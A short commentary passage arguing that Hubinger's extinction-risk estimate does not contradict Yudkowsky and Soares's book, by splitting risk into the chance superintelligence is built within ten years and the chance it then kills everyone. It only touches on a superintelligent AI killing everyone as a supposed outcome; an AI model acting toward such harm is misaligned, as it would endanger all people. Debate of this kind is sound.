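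Hubinger's estimate doesn't contradict the book. The book is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, while his figure also depends on whether anybody does so within ten years. Someone who thinks there is a 12% chance of that, and a 95% chance that it would then kill everyone, arrives at a risk of about 11%. So does someone who puts those chances at 55% and 20%, but only the first person believes the book's title. Hubinger's view of current models doesn't show that he disagrees with the book either, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that today's chatbots could kill everyone. To find out whether he disagrees, someone would have to ask him how likely extinction is once superintelligence exists.
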